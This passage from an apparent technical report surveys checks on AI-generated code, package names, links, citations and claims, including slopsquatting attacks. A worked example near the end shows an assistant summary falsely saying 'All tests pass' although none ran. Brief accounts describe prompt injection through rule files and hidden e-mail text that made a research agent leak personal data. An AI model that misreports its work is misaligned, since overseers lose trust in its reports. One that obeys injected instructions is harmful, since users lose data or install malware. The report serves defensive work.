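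Majdoub and colleagues combined documentation with checking. Their system retrieves documentation, writes the program, compiles it, and has a second agent compare it with the documentation and request corrections. On 300 tasks, it reduced library errors by 38% to 55% across five models. For GPT-5, errors fell from 168 to 104, invented libraries from 28 to 11, and deprecated ones from 49 to 31. With DeepSeek-V3, the group also removed one part at a time:

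| Version of the system | Library errors |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 196 |
| Without documentation | 177 |
| Without the checking agent | 149 |
| Without compilation | 132 |
| Complete system | 114 |

Documentation made the biggest difference, but the checking agent also relies on it, so removing it weakens the checks too. The results don't measure whether the programs worked as intended, since a program counted as correct if it compiled and met the requirements for library use.

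A trial run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with the exact library versions installed, finds faults that documentation and type checkers both miss. In one example from *When LLMs Lag Behind*, GPT-4o mini called SciPy's `cubature` with `rule='genz-malek'`. The `rule` argument exists, but the correct value is `genz-malik`. A type checker would catch this only if the stub listed the permitted values, and many stubs accept any text, whereas running the line exposes the mistake. A sandbox can also turn Python's deprecation warnings into errors, which catches deprecated functions if the library issues such warnings.

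A trial run tests only the lines it executes. `get_rates` needs a network connection and a working exchange-rate service, and many sandboxes block network access. The test might therefore replace `requests.get` with a stand-in that accepts any argument, including the invalid `retries=3`. A type checker would catch this error without a network connection.

Preparing the sandbox also carries a risk, because installing a package can run code from it. Majdoub and colleagues' system automatically installs any missing package it finds on PyPI, so if an attacker had registered an invented name, it would install the attacker's package.

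## Checking package names against public registries

A single web request shows whether a package name exists in a registry. Most mistakes happen earlier, when determining which name to look up. A package that exists may still be dangerous, because anyone can publish on PyPI or npm.

### From code to package names

The check collects names from install commands, such as `pip install requests`, and from import statements. An install command gives the exact package name, but an import gives the name of a module (a unit of code inside a package), and the module's name can differ from the package's. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) point out in *We Have a Package for You!* that a code snippet alone never shows with certainty which packages it needs.

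Extracting package names from text can produce false alarms. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a detector that at first searched the whole reply and reported words such as "github" from ordinary sentences. When a user typed "Install requests, flask and pandas.", the detector treated "and" as a package. Searching only code blocks and parsing their imports removed most of the early false alarms.

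Suppose the assistant writes a new file for the billing application with five imports:

| Import | What the check does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `json` | Finds it in the list of Python's standard library | Nothing to install |
| `billing.customers` | Finds it in the repository | Nothing to install |
| `requests` | Finds it in the project's lockfile | Exists |
| `yaml` | Converts the name to PyYAML and finds that on PyPI | Exists, but the project must declare it |
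| The made-up mailer from the invoice reply | Finds no package of that name on PyPI | Absent |

A check against PyPI needs to skip Python's standard library modules because they are not listed there. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of counting modules such as `os` and `math` as invented in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*. For small open models that had to recommend packages, it raised the rate of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 32.3% under default settings, and by up to 9.4 percentage points with other text-generation methods.

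The next step converts import names to package names. Developers install `yaml` as PyYAML, `cv2` as opencv-python and `PIL` as Pillow, so looking up the import name may raise a false alarm or find an unrelated package. For *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026), Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui had six models write 1,134 programs for ordinary Python tasks. Only two imported names, `cv2` and `dateutil`, had no package of the same name, and both come from popular packages. With a conversion table of 15 names, the check found no invented packages.

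The conversion should apply only to imports. If the output contains `pip install yaml`, pip fetches the package with exactly that name, so the check must look up `yaml` itself. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) follows this rule, using a public table of about 1,157 import names. Rarer mismatches between import and package names still cause false alarms. For packages that are already installed, Python can report which package supplies each module, which is more reliable than any table.

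JavaScript imports usually match the package name, but not always. Code for the web framework Ember correctly imports `@ember/service`, yet npm has no package by that name because Ember includes the module in its main package.

The check then compares each name with the project's manifest and lockfile. The manifest, such as `requirements.txt` or `package.json`, lists the packages the developers chose. The lockfile records the exact version of every installed package, including indirect dependencies. A name in the lockfile is already in use, so only new names need a registry lookup.

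### Querying the registry

The check must look up each package name in the registry that the install command will use. Finding a name in a JavaScript registry doesn't show that a Python package with that name exists, and a company's private packages may exist only on its own server. The public registry may have no package under a private name, or it may have one uploaded by someone outside the company. In 2021, the security researcher Alex Birsan showed that package managers could silently install the outsider's package instead of the private one.

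The check also has to follow the registry's naming rules. PyPI ignores case and treats hyphens, underscores and full stops as the same character. A name with a space can't exist on either registry, so it needs no lookup.

The check records "exists" if PyPI or npm returns the package's record, "absent" if it returns 404, the web's standard "not found" code, and "unknown" if there is a timeout, a server error or a rate-limit message. Churilov was stricter and accepted "absent" only if two separate services both returned 404 in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A check on live output can't wait that long, but it can try a second service and record "unknown" if the two disagree.

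Go packages need a different lookup because their names are web-style paths such as `golang.org/x/text`. Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Secure or Suspect?*, tested whether each path was reachable and counted every failure as an invented package. This method would also misclassify a real package as invented if its server was briefly down.

### How often models invent packages

In a 2025 USENIX Security paper, Spracklen and colleagues measured a baseline for how often models available in early 2024 named packages that didn't exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript, then collected package names from the install commands and by asking each model which packages the task needed. On average, 5.2% of the packages from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models didn't exist. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.6%.

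Many of the invented names recurred when the prompt was repeated. The group took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name appeared all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%.

Churilov gave the same set of prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 replies. Version 4 of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all earlier figures:

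| Model | Invented, of all package mentions | In Python | In JavaScript | Replies with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 4.4% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 5.6% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 2.2% |

DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, does about as well as the commercial ones, so the large gap between open and commercial models in 2024 is gone at this level of capability. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share of invented package mentions but the lowest share of replies containing one, partly because it gave no usable code for 32% of the prompts. Every model did worse in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result.

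Churilov tested the models without lookup tools and didn't test any agents. An agent that searches PyPI before it writes an install command may do much better. The comparison with 2024 is also rough, because the two studies extracted names differently. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower their rates.

The rate of invented package names depends heavily on the request. In Churilov's data, 2.3% to 3.1% of package mentions were invented when the prompt was a real question from Stack Overflow, and 4.8% to 5.4% when a language model had written the prompt from package descriptions. Hillah and colleagues probably found no invented packages because the ordinary tasks they used mostly call for well-known libraries.

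Small models recommend nonexistent packages much more often. Djire and colleagues tested eight open models with one to eight billion parameters in four programming languages, and between 16% and 48% of the recommended packages didn't exist. Compressing a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware usually raises the rate further. When Haque and colleagues stored their smallest model's weights in 4 bits each, its rate rose from 54% to 99% in one test, although one larger model improved on one dataset.

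Putting real package names in the prompt helps small models in some languages. In Djire and colleagues' tests, it cut the average rate from 29.7% to 18.1% but raised it in JavaScript for seven of the eight models.

### How errors in the check inflated the rates

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. The later version used the same replies, but a better check lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098:

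| Reason for removing the mention | Mentions |
|---|---|
| It was the import name of a real package | 189 |
| The package already existed when the model wrote the reply | 51 |
| The registry wouldn't accept such a name | 44 |
| The lookup was inconclusive | 11 |
| It was another spelling of a real package | 1 |

In a working output check, most of these would have been false alarms. Import names are the largest group for every model, and a conversion table removes most of them. The 51 real packages were missing from the old list that the first versions used. A stored list is faster than a live lookup, but it becomes outdated as soon as somebody publishes a new package. A sensible compromise is to query the live registry whenever a name isn't on the list.

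No registry would accept the 44 impossible names, so an attacker can't use them, and a study of security risk can leave them out. A check on code should still report them as errors, because an install command that contains one will fail.

### Slopsquatting

An attacker can put coding questions to a model, note which packages in its answers don't exist, and publish malicious packages under those names. Hillah and colleagues say Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word for this, slopsquatting, in April 2025. When a developer gets one of the same names from a model and installs the package, the attacker's code runs on the developer's machine. Publishing is free, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews a first upload.

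A plain existence check doesn't stop the attack once the attacker has registered the name, because the lookup then returns "exists" and the installation succeeds. Before that, the lookup returns "absent" and trying to install the package fails harmlessly. Catching the name at this earlier stage is still useful, because an invented name left in a requirements file could become dangerous months later.

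An experiment from early 2024 showed that people install packages whose names were invented by models. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes how the security researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing. It was downloaded 30,000 times in three months, though some of those downloads were probably automated.

Some invented package names are more valuable to attackers because many models produce them, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. The five models in Churilov's study had 104 invented names in common, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. Attackers cannot register all of these, because four of the npm names begin with `@ember/`, a prefix that only the Ember organisation can use, and PyPI also blocks some names.

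Churilov also found that of the 2,282 package names that models invented in April 2026, 25 (1.1%) had been registered by early November. One of the 25 packages had contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers and defenders also register invented names, so the number of attacks is unknown.

The list of shared names had become public by mistake on April 30, so the study could test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. About 1% of the names in each group were registered (1 of 104 published names and 24 of 2,178 unpublished ones). But the groups were small, and the study could have detected only a rise to about 10% or more.

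A plain lookup in November would thus have caught almost 99% of the names invented in April. That figure overstates how well the check works, because any package an attacker had registered before the test began would have counted as real and been left out.

Malware records show only some of those earlier registrations. At least 23 of the package names the models suggested had once hosted malware. Ten were on PyPI, which has deleted the packages, so a lookup now returns "absent". The other 13 were on npm, which replaced each package with a placeholder. A lookup finds the placeholder and returns "exists", so a check on npm packages needs a rule that recognises and rejects placeholders.

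### Signals beyond existence

A second layer examines packages that do exist. It can use several signals, none of which is reliable alone:

| Signal | Why it may help | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Age and number of releases | A package made for slopsquatting is often new | Every honest package starts out new |
| Downloads | A widely used package has more people who might notice malware | Lanyado's test package had 30,000 |
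| Maintainers and a link to source code | They suggest an active project | Public data may omit maintainers, and an attacker can add a link |
| Similarity to a popular name | It can expose an imitation | Many invented names don't resemble one |
| Malware records | Somebody has already identified the package as malicious | They don't cover new attacks |

A package's age is more informative when compared with the model's training cutoff. A model without search tools can't have learned about a package that first appeared after that date. If it suggests one and the name wasn't in the prompt, then probably either the match is a coincidence or someone registered the package knowing that models invent that name.

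Similarity to real package names is hard to use as a check. Socket, a company that sells package security tools, notes that only 13% of the invented names in Spracklen and colleagues' study were one character away from a real one. Allowing two edits catches more names but is nearly useless across a whole registry, because so many names are that close to a registered one. npm has about 4.2 million names and PyPI has 857,000, and Churilov found that 81 of the 104 shared names were within two edits of one of them. Comparing only with popular packages makes more sense.

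A check can query OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, for malware records. The same query finds legitimate packages with known vulnerabilities, which models also recommend. In one test by Haque and colleagues, about 12% of the real packages suggested by the smallest model had a known vulnerability.

Hillah and colleagues combine some of these signals into a probability that the package is invented or malicious. A name missing from PyPI scores 0.98, and a failed lookup scores 0.5, meaning it provides no information. A package less than 180 days old with no listed author scores 0.30, a figure the group chose by judgement rather than measured. A team could then block anything above 0.9 and send anything else above 0.2 to a person.

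In a test on 1,734 programs, including 600 written for prompts about obscure or made-up libraries, the extra rules flagged ten programs that a plain lookup had passed. The flags came from two new packages, both named in the prompts. Neither package had a malware record, and both may well be legitimate. The test shows that the rules can flag a new package for review, but not that they can find an attack.

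### A two-layer detector

Raj and Sahu's detector, published in August 2026, combines a PyPI lookup with a classifier trained on ten features of a package and its name. If either check flags a package, the system prompts the model to try again, then passes the task to a larger model. They tested it using Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 3.3 70B as the fallback, on 300 Python requests, about a third of which were designed to trick the model into using a nonexistent package.

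| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| No alarm on the first attempt | 186 |
| No alarm after a retry | 28 |
| No alarm after switching to the larger model | 14 |
| Still flagged, or not completed | 72 |

The system therefore produced code without an alarm for 228 requests, or 76%. Nobody checked all of the detector's verdicts by hand, so this figure doesn't measure how often it was right. The larger model failed on 71 of the 85 requests passed to it, often with the same invented names. Raj and Sahu suspect that a fallback model from a different family would do better, but they didn't test one.

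The detector raised 179 alarms, 90 of them for packages already on PyPI. In Raj and Sahu's list of flagged names, 36 of those 90 alarms were for `PIL`, and another 18 were for names such as `skimage` and `faiss`, which are also the import names of well-known projects. Many of these alarms may therefore be false, since a program that imports `PIL` is correct if the developer has installed Pillow. Raj and Sahu instead conclude that about half of the invented names belong to low-quality imitations, which a plain lookup would miss.

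The order of the steps probably caused many of these false alarms. The detector converts an import name to a package name only if PyPI has no package under the import name. PyPI has a package called `pil`, so the detector checked that package instead of Pillow. Raj and Sahu chose this order because an attacker might register an import name and hope that somebody installs it. Churilov treats imports and install commands separately, which addresses the same danger with fewer false alarms.

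The classifier added little over a simple rule. Two features, the number of maintainers and a link to GitHub, supplied 82% of its signal. A rule that flagged a package only if it had no maintainers and no GitHub link had an average F1 score of 0.99, compared with 0.98 for the classifier, though each model's test set had only 2 to 12 invented packages. Preparing the names better made more difference. On overlapping sets of requests, improved extraction cut the share that the first model gave up on from 79% to 57%. Adding the table of import names, along with a software update, cut it to 30%.

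Checking for a listed maintainer or GitHub link can wrongly flag legitimate new packages, which may have neither for months. An attacker could also add a convincing link to pass the check, but Raj and Sahu didn't test this.

### Allowlists and lockfiles

A company can keep an allowlist, a list of packages that somebody has approved. The check passes names on the list and sends the rest to a person, so unfamiliar packages aren't judged automatically. This stops a newly registered malicious package even if its age, author and description look normal. However, the review delays developers who need a package that isn't on the list.

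Something outside the model has to enforce the list, such as a private server that holds only approved packages. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* that malicious instruction files can steer coding agents to packages an attacker has chosen.

A lockfile protects a project after the first installation. It usually stores a hash of each package file, so the installer can reject a file that has changed. The command `npm ci` also stops with an error if the manifest and lockfile disagree, which keeps a name added only to the manifest out of an automated build. But a lockfile records malicious packages in the same way as safe ones, so the name check matters most when a change adds a name to either file, before anything installs the package.

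Neither the name check nor the allowlist covers the other packages that an approved package installs. If an attacker takes over one of these indirect dependencies, the name in the generated code is still correct. Scanning the lockfile against malware records can catch a compromised indirect dependency, but only if somebody has reported the attack.

### Preventing invented names with PackMonitor

Constrained decoding can enforce a list of packages while the model is writing. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that detects `pip install` in a code block, then allows only text that could still become one of 706,618 names from PyPI until the command ends.

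They tested it on five open models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts designed to provoke invented packages. The tool cut the share of recommended packages that didn't exist from between 3.3% and 8.4% to zero for every model, as the design guarantees. Replies took 7% to 28% longer. Building the structure that stores the names takes 4.4 seconds, but the tool does this only once and then loads it in under a tenth of a second.

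The models' scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, didn't change, since the tool acts only on install commands. Retraining DeepSeek-Coder to avoid invented packages cut its rate of invented packages from 16.1% to 2.7% on another set of prompts, but also lowered its HumanEval score from 72.6% to 45.7%.

PackMonitor guarantees only that a package name is on the list. If the model was about to invent a name, PackMonitor makes it write a real one instead, which may belong to a package that does something else. The full PyPI list also includes any malicious package that PyPI hasn't yet removed. A company can solve that problem by substituting its own allowlist, but the model may still name the wrong package. PackMonitor also needs control over the model's choice of tokens, which most commercial services don't offer.

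Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor only on `pip install` commands in chat replies, not on requirements files, build files or coding agents. The invoice assistant put the mailer package it had invented in `requirements.txt`, so this version of the tool wouldn't have stopped it. Looking up the package names in the finished file would have.

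## Checking web addresses and citations

The invoice reply cites a documentation page, `docs.example.com/invoice-mailer/attachments`, for its 10 MB attachment limit. PyPI lists every package it offers, but no index covers the whole web, so a check has to request the page from the site to find out whether it exists.

### From an address to a verdict

The check first extracts the address from the text. Many programs search for `http://` or `https://` and would miss this link because the assistant left out the prefix. They can also pick up extra characters, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence.

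The check then normalises the address so that different spellings of it lead to a single lookup. It adds a missing `https://`, puts the site's name in lower case, and drops anything after a `#`, which only marks a place within the page. Removing tracking labels such as `utm_source` makes it easier to find an archived copy later, because a web archive may have saved the page only under the plain address.

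The check then sends a HEAD request, which asks for the server's response without the page's contents. Some servers reject these, so it falls back to an ordinary GET request. It follows any redirects and reads the final status code:

| Response | Usual meaning | What the check does |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The server returned a page | Records "exists", unless the page is an error message |
| 404 or 410 | The page isn't there | Looks in a web archive |
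| 403 | The server refuses this visitor | Records "unknown" |
| 429 | Too many requests | Waits, tries again, then records "unknown" |
| 500 and above, or no reply | The server has a problem | Tries again, then records "unknown" |

When a link returns a 404 error, the check queries the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages, to find out whether the page ever existed. If there is a saved copy, the link is stale, and the check can offer the copy as a replacement. If there isn't, the model probably invented the link.

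*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents urlhealth, a URL checker written in 83 lines of Python. It classifies each address as live, dead, likely hallucinated or unknown, and consults a web archive only after a 404. If a model invents a whole domain, the connection fails and urlhealth returns "unknown", even though a nonexistent domain is good evidence against the link. A stricter check would treat a nonexistent domain like a 404.

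### Where status codes mislead

Academic publishers often block automated visitors. In one of Rao and colleagues' datasets, 7% to 17% of each model's links returned 403, so a check that treated 403 as "absent" would have raised many false alarms. The group reopened 600 links of unknown status in a real browser controlled by software, and 89% were live or belonged to a working site that blocked the visit. Only one of the 383 links that had returned 403 was dead, compared with 48% of the links where the connection had failed.

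Reddit limits automated requests so heavily that it can distort measurements of dead links. It accounted for 18% of GPT-5.1's links, and the ones the group tried individually all worked. Counting every Reddit link as dead would have raised the model's share of links that don't resolve from 8.5% to 26.7%.

A check can also wrongly pass a missing page if the site returns 200 with a message such as "Sorry, we can't find that". To detect this, the check can request a random address on the same site. If that also returns 200, the status code is no evidence that the cited page exists. Parked domains, which show only adverts after the original owner has left, also return 200. A paywall may return 200 with a login form, so the check can't tell whether the article behind it is the right one.

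The archive never saved some real pages, so links to them look invented once the pages disappear. It has also saved some error pages, which can make an invented link look like a real one that has stopped working.

### Addresses that a checker should not fetch

A request sends the full web address to the site's server. If the address contains personal data, such as someone's e-mail address after a question mark, the site's owner could read it in the server's log. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes this risk for agents that open pages by themselves. The Record reported a flaw, since fixed, that let attackers use hidden text in an e-mail to make OpenAI's research agent send an employee's name and address to their server. A link checker that fetches every address a model writes could leak data in the same way. Looking up an address in a web archive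 also sends it to an outside organisation.

OpenAI's agents automatically fetch only addresses that an independent index already lists as public. Another safeguard, Safe Url, detects when a request would transmit something from the conversation, and OpenAI then asks the user or blocks the request. The index rule is awkward for a link checker because invented addresses are the least likely to be in the index. The checker can still report that an address isn't listed and leave a person to check it.

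A link checker inside a company's network may reach systems that outsiders can't, such as an administration page with no password. It should find which machine an address leads to, refuse to connect if that machine is on a private network, and repeat this check after every redirect. It should send no cookies or passwords, since some links cancel an order or delete a record when a logged-in visitor opens them.

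### How often assistants invent links

Rao and colleagues used two sets of questions. The first, DRBench, has 100 research tasks in Chinese and English, with stored answers from many systems. The paper reports 53,090 links across the whole set, including 23,269 from the ten systems Rao and colleagues analysed. Eight of the ten are models with web search, and two are deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports.

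| System | Links | Not resolving | Invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
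| GPT-4o mini search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The four GPT models produced about 110 dead links in total, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Rao and colleagues suspect that these models wrote the links without taking them from search results. The archive lookup could also have missed real pages if it included tracking labels in their addresses. By contrast, about two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent were stale, which suggests that it cited real pages from an outdated index. A fresher index or a saved copy would help with stale links, and restricting the system to citing pages it has retrieved would help with invented ones.

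Together, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the other eight systems. But Gemini's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent did better than most of the ordinary search models. An agent's design therefore seems to matter more than the number of searches, though all ten systems are now old.

The second set, ExpertQA, has 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. Three newer models produced 168,021 links, of which 8.2% didn't resolve. The rate was 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across fields, the rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate reached 17.4% in medicine. The group took these links from the providers' records of search results and sources, so the figures reflect the search tools at least as much as the models.

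Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented addresses conservative, partly because they don't count 403 responses as failures. But they do count timeouts and server errors as failures, and they classify a real page that has since vanished as invented if the archive never saved it. The true rates could therefore be lower.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that archive gaps can greatly inflate the count of invented links. The study applied a similar test to links cited in conversations that 613 people had donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and classed between 0.3% and 1.9% of each assistant's links as hallucinated. But 3,190 of ChatGPT's 3,277 "hallucinated" links had come from its search tool, so the model can't have made them up. Most were presumably real pages that disappeared without leaving an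 archived copy. That leaves 87 of ChatGPT's 168,510 cited links, or 0.05%, as possible inventions, plus any among the links that the test couldn't classify.

A developer who has the search log can therefore first compare each cited link with the addresses the search tool returned. This simpler check needs no network request and leaks no data. Only links missing from the log then need to be checked against a web archive to test whether they were invented.

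### Letting a model check its own links

Rao and colleagues also had three models answer 435 of the ExpertQA questions with urlhealth as a tool. The models could test their links and replace the bad ones over several rounds.

| Model | Not resolving, without the tool | Not resolving, with the tool | Unknown, of all links proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
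| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

Some of the unknown links are probably dead too, and the middle column doesn't count them. In the browser test, 9% to 14% of each model's unknown links were dead. If the same was true here, another 1.4% to 2.2% of all links were dead. Even with those added, the improvement for GPT-5.1 and Gemini is large.

A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but didn't act on the results. It kept proposing links that urlhealth had already flagged, and 48 invented links persisted for as many as 14 rounds. In its final answers, 7.5% of links were not live. A developer can avoid this by having ordinary software remove flagged links regardless of the model's response.

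### Matching a citation to a record

A check can compare a reference's title, authors, year, journal and often its DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) with published records. Crossref registers DOIs and publishes the details recorded for each one.

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) describes a full procedure for checking citations. It first looks up the DOI and compares the registered title with the cited one. The titles match if their similarity score, based on the number of single-character edits between them, is at least 85%. If the DOI check is inconclusive, the procedure tries any identifier from the preprint server arXiv, then searches for the title in Crossref and in OpenAlex, an open index of research.

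| What the lookups find | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The identifier leads to a work with the cited title | Verified |
| The identifier fails or leads to another work, but the cited title exists | Real work, wrong identifier |
| The identifier leads to another work, and no search finds the cited title | Mismatch, possibly invented |
| The closest title is 50% to 85% similar | Partial match, for a person to examine |
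| Every search finished, and nothing was similar | Not found |
| Nothing matched, and at least one search failed | Not checked |

Partial matches need the most care. İlter found nine "chimeric" references, which combine details of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One gave the correct arXiv identifier for the paper Self-Refine but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. This reference would pass a check that only tests whether the identifier works.

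A similar check works for court cases. In *United States v. Farris*, 171 F.4th 920 (6th Cir. 2026), 171 is the volume and 920 is the first page in a series of law reports. The check can look these up in a case-law database and compare the names, court and year. If a model attaches an invented name to a real volume and page, the lookup returns a different case. A very recent or unpublished decision may be missing from the database, so a failed lookup is weaker evidence that such a citation is invented.

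### How reliable citation checkers are

Such a check can go badly wrong, as İlter's first attempt did. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 surveys of language-model research could not be traced. A corrected version in November found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 939 citations flagged in the first version was fabricated.

The first version read the references from PDF files. Where a PDF lost a space, the program joined a DOI to the text after it and reported it as a broken identifier. It also treated pieces of tables as citations and extracted nothing from 16 of the papers. The second version read the authors' source files instead.

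Even then, the automatic stage performed poorly. It marked 49 references as mismatched or not found, but only five of these were fabricated (10% precision), out of 13 fabrications in total (38% recall). It classed the other eight as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones. Comparing authors helped little, and İlter found most of the chimeric references by reading the entries.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five public tools on 104 references from three documents. They had judged 33 of the references to be problematic, a category that includes wrong DOIs as well as inventions. Their counts give these rates:

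| Tool | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% | 51% |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% | 47% |

Almost a third of these references were bad. If only 1% were, Hallucinator's precision would fall from 51% to about 2%. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors partly to faulty PDF extraction and gaps in the databases. A check on a model's reply avoids the extraction problem because it can read the text directly or require separate fields for each reference's title, authors and DOI.

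### Invented citations in papers and court filings

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common invented citations are without judging each reference individually. The researchers searched scholarly indexes for the titles of 111 million references and measured how much the share without a match had risen since before ChatGPT. Ordinary errors already left some references unmatched before then, so the researchers attribute only the increase to language models. By August 2025, the increase was 0.21% of references on the biology preprint server bioRxiv, 0.27% in the medical archive PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science and law papers. The projected total for all of 2025 is 146,932 invented citations.

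An audit in *The Lancet* found a much lower rate in PubMed Central, with 4,046 fabricated references among about 97 million, or 0.004%, according to Badalova and Mayr. Most of the gap probably comes from the method. The audit covered only references with a DOI or PubMed number, which invented references often lack. Its period, January 2023 to February 2026, also included months when invented citations were still rare. Both studies found a steep rise. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

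Invented references also appear in computer science papers. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found them in nearly 300 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that confirmed cases at the main computing education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Its automatic search covered several publications and produced 464 candidates, but manual review confirmed only 30.

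Peer review removes few invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 preprints into journals and estimate that 85% of the invented references were still there after publication. Some of the invented works then get their own entries in Google Scholar, because it lists works that other papers cite. A checker that treats any Google Scholar entry as proof that a work exists will accept some invented references, and the number of entries for invented works is growing.

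The main record for court filings is a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It lists decisions about parties who relied on material that AI had made up, so it misses inventions that no court noticed. It had about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by October 12, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill. Some of the increase may come from judges and opponents checking more often. One decision can also cover many inventions. In August 2026, a Florida appeals court found at least 46 in one attorney's filings, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

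UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new US court rule under which filings must include verification that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A lookup can confirm that a case exists, but not that it supports the lawyer's argument. Charlotin's database records fabrication and misrepresentation separately. For a British immigration case from November 2025, it lists one fabricated decision and four that the lawyer had misrepresented. A lookup would have caught only the fabricated one. Zhao and colleagues believe that misuse of real sources is also more common than invention in research papers. Address checks have the same weakness, since a live page may not support the claim.

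## Checking statements in prose against source documents

Even if the documentation page linked in `send_invoice.py` exists, a check must still determine whether it supports the comment's attachment limit of "up to 10 MB". Software can search for a function name because it is a fixed string, but the same statement can be worded in many ways. The page might support the limit with "we reject anything larger than ten megabytes", which shares almost no words with the comment. Another page might contain the exact phrase "up to 10 MB", but only in a paragraph about incoming mail.

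### Groundedness and truth

A groundedness check tests whether given source documents support a statement, not whether the statement is true. Suppose an assistant answers questions from a mail provider's help page, which says attachments can be "up to 10 MB". If the provider cut the limit to 5 MB last month and forgot to update the page, the answer "up to 10 MB" is grounded but false. If the assistant adds that the provider blocks `.exe` files, which the page doesn't mention, that statement is ungrounded but may well be true.

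Many researchers call groundedness "faithfulness" and truth "factuality". As in research on code, "hallucination" refers to several different faults, and *Mycelium* (2026) warns that hallucination detectors often solve substantially different problems. Most of the checks below test groundedness, because the source documents are available, while establishing the truth might take research.

### From a summary to verdicts

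The usual procedure splits the text into single claims, finds the relevant passage for each, and decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Suppose the assistant repairs its payment reminder code and finishes with this summary: "The new code writes a reminder for any invoice more than 30 days late. The letter follows the company's style guide. All tests pass." The source documents available for the check are the code change and a log of the commands the assistant ran.

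| Claim | Relevant passage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders are for invoices more than 30 days late | `return invoice.days_late > 30`, and a function that stops early for all other invoices | Supported |
| The letter follows the style guide | None | Not mentioned |
| All tests pass | pytest found no test called `test_overdue`, and the assistant ran no others | Contradicted |

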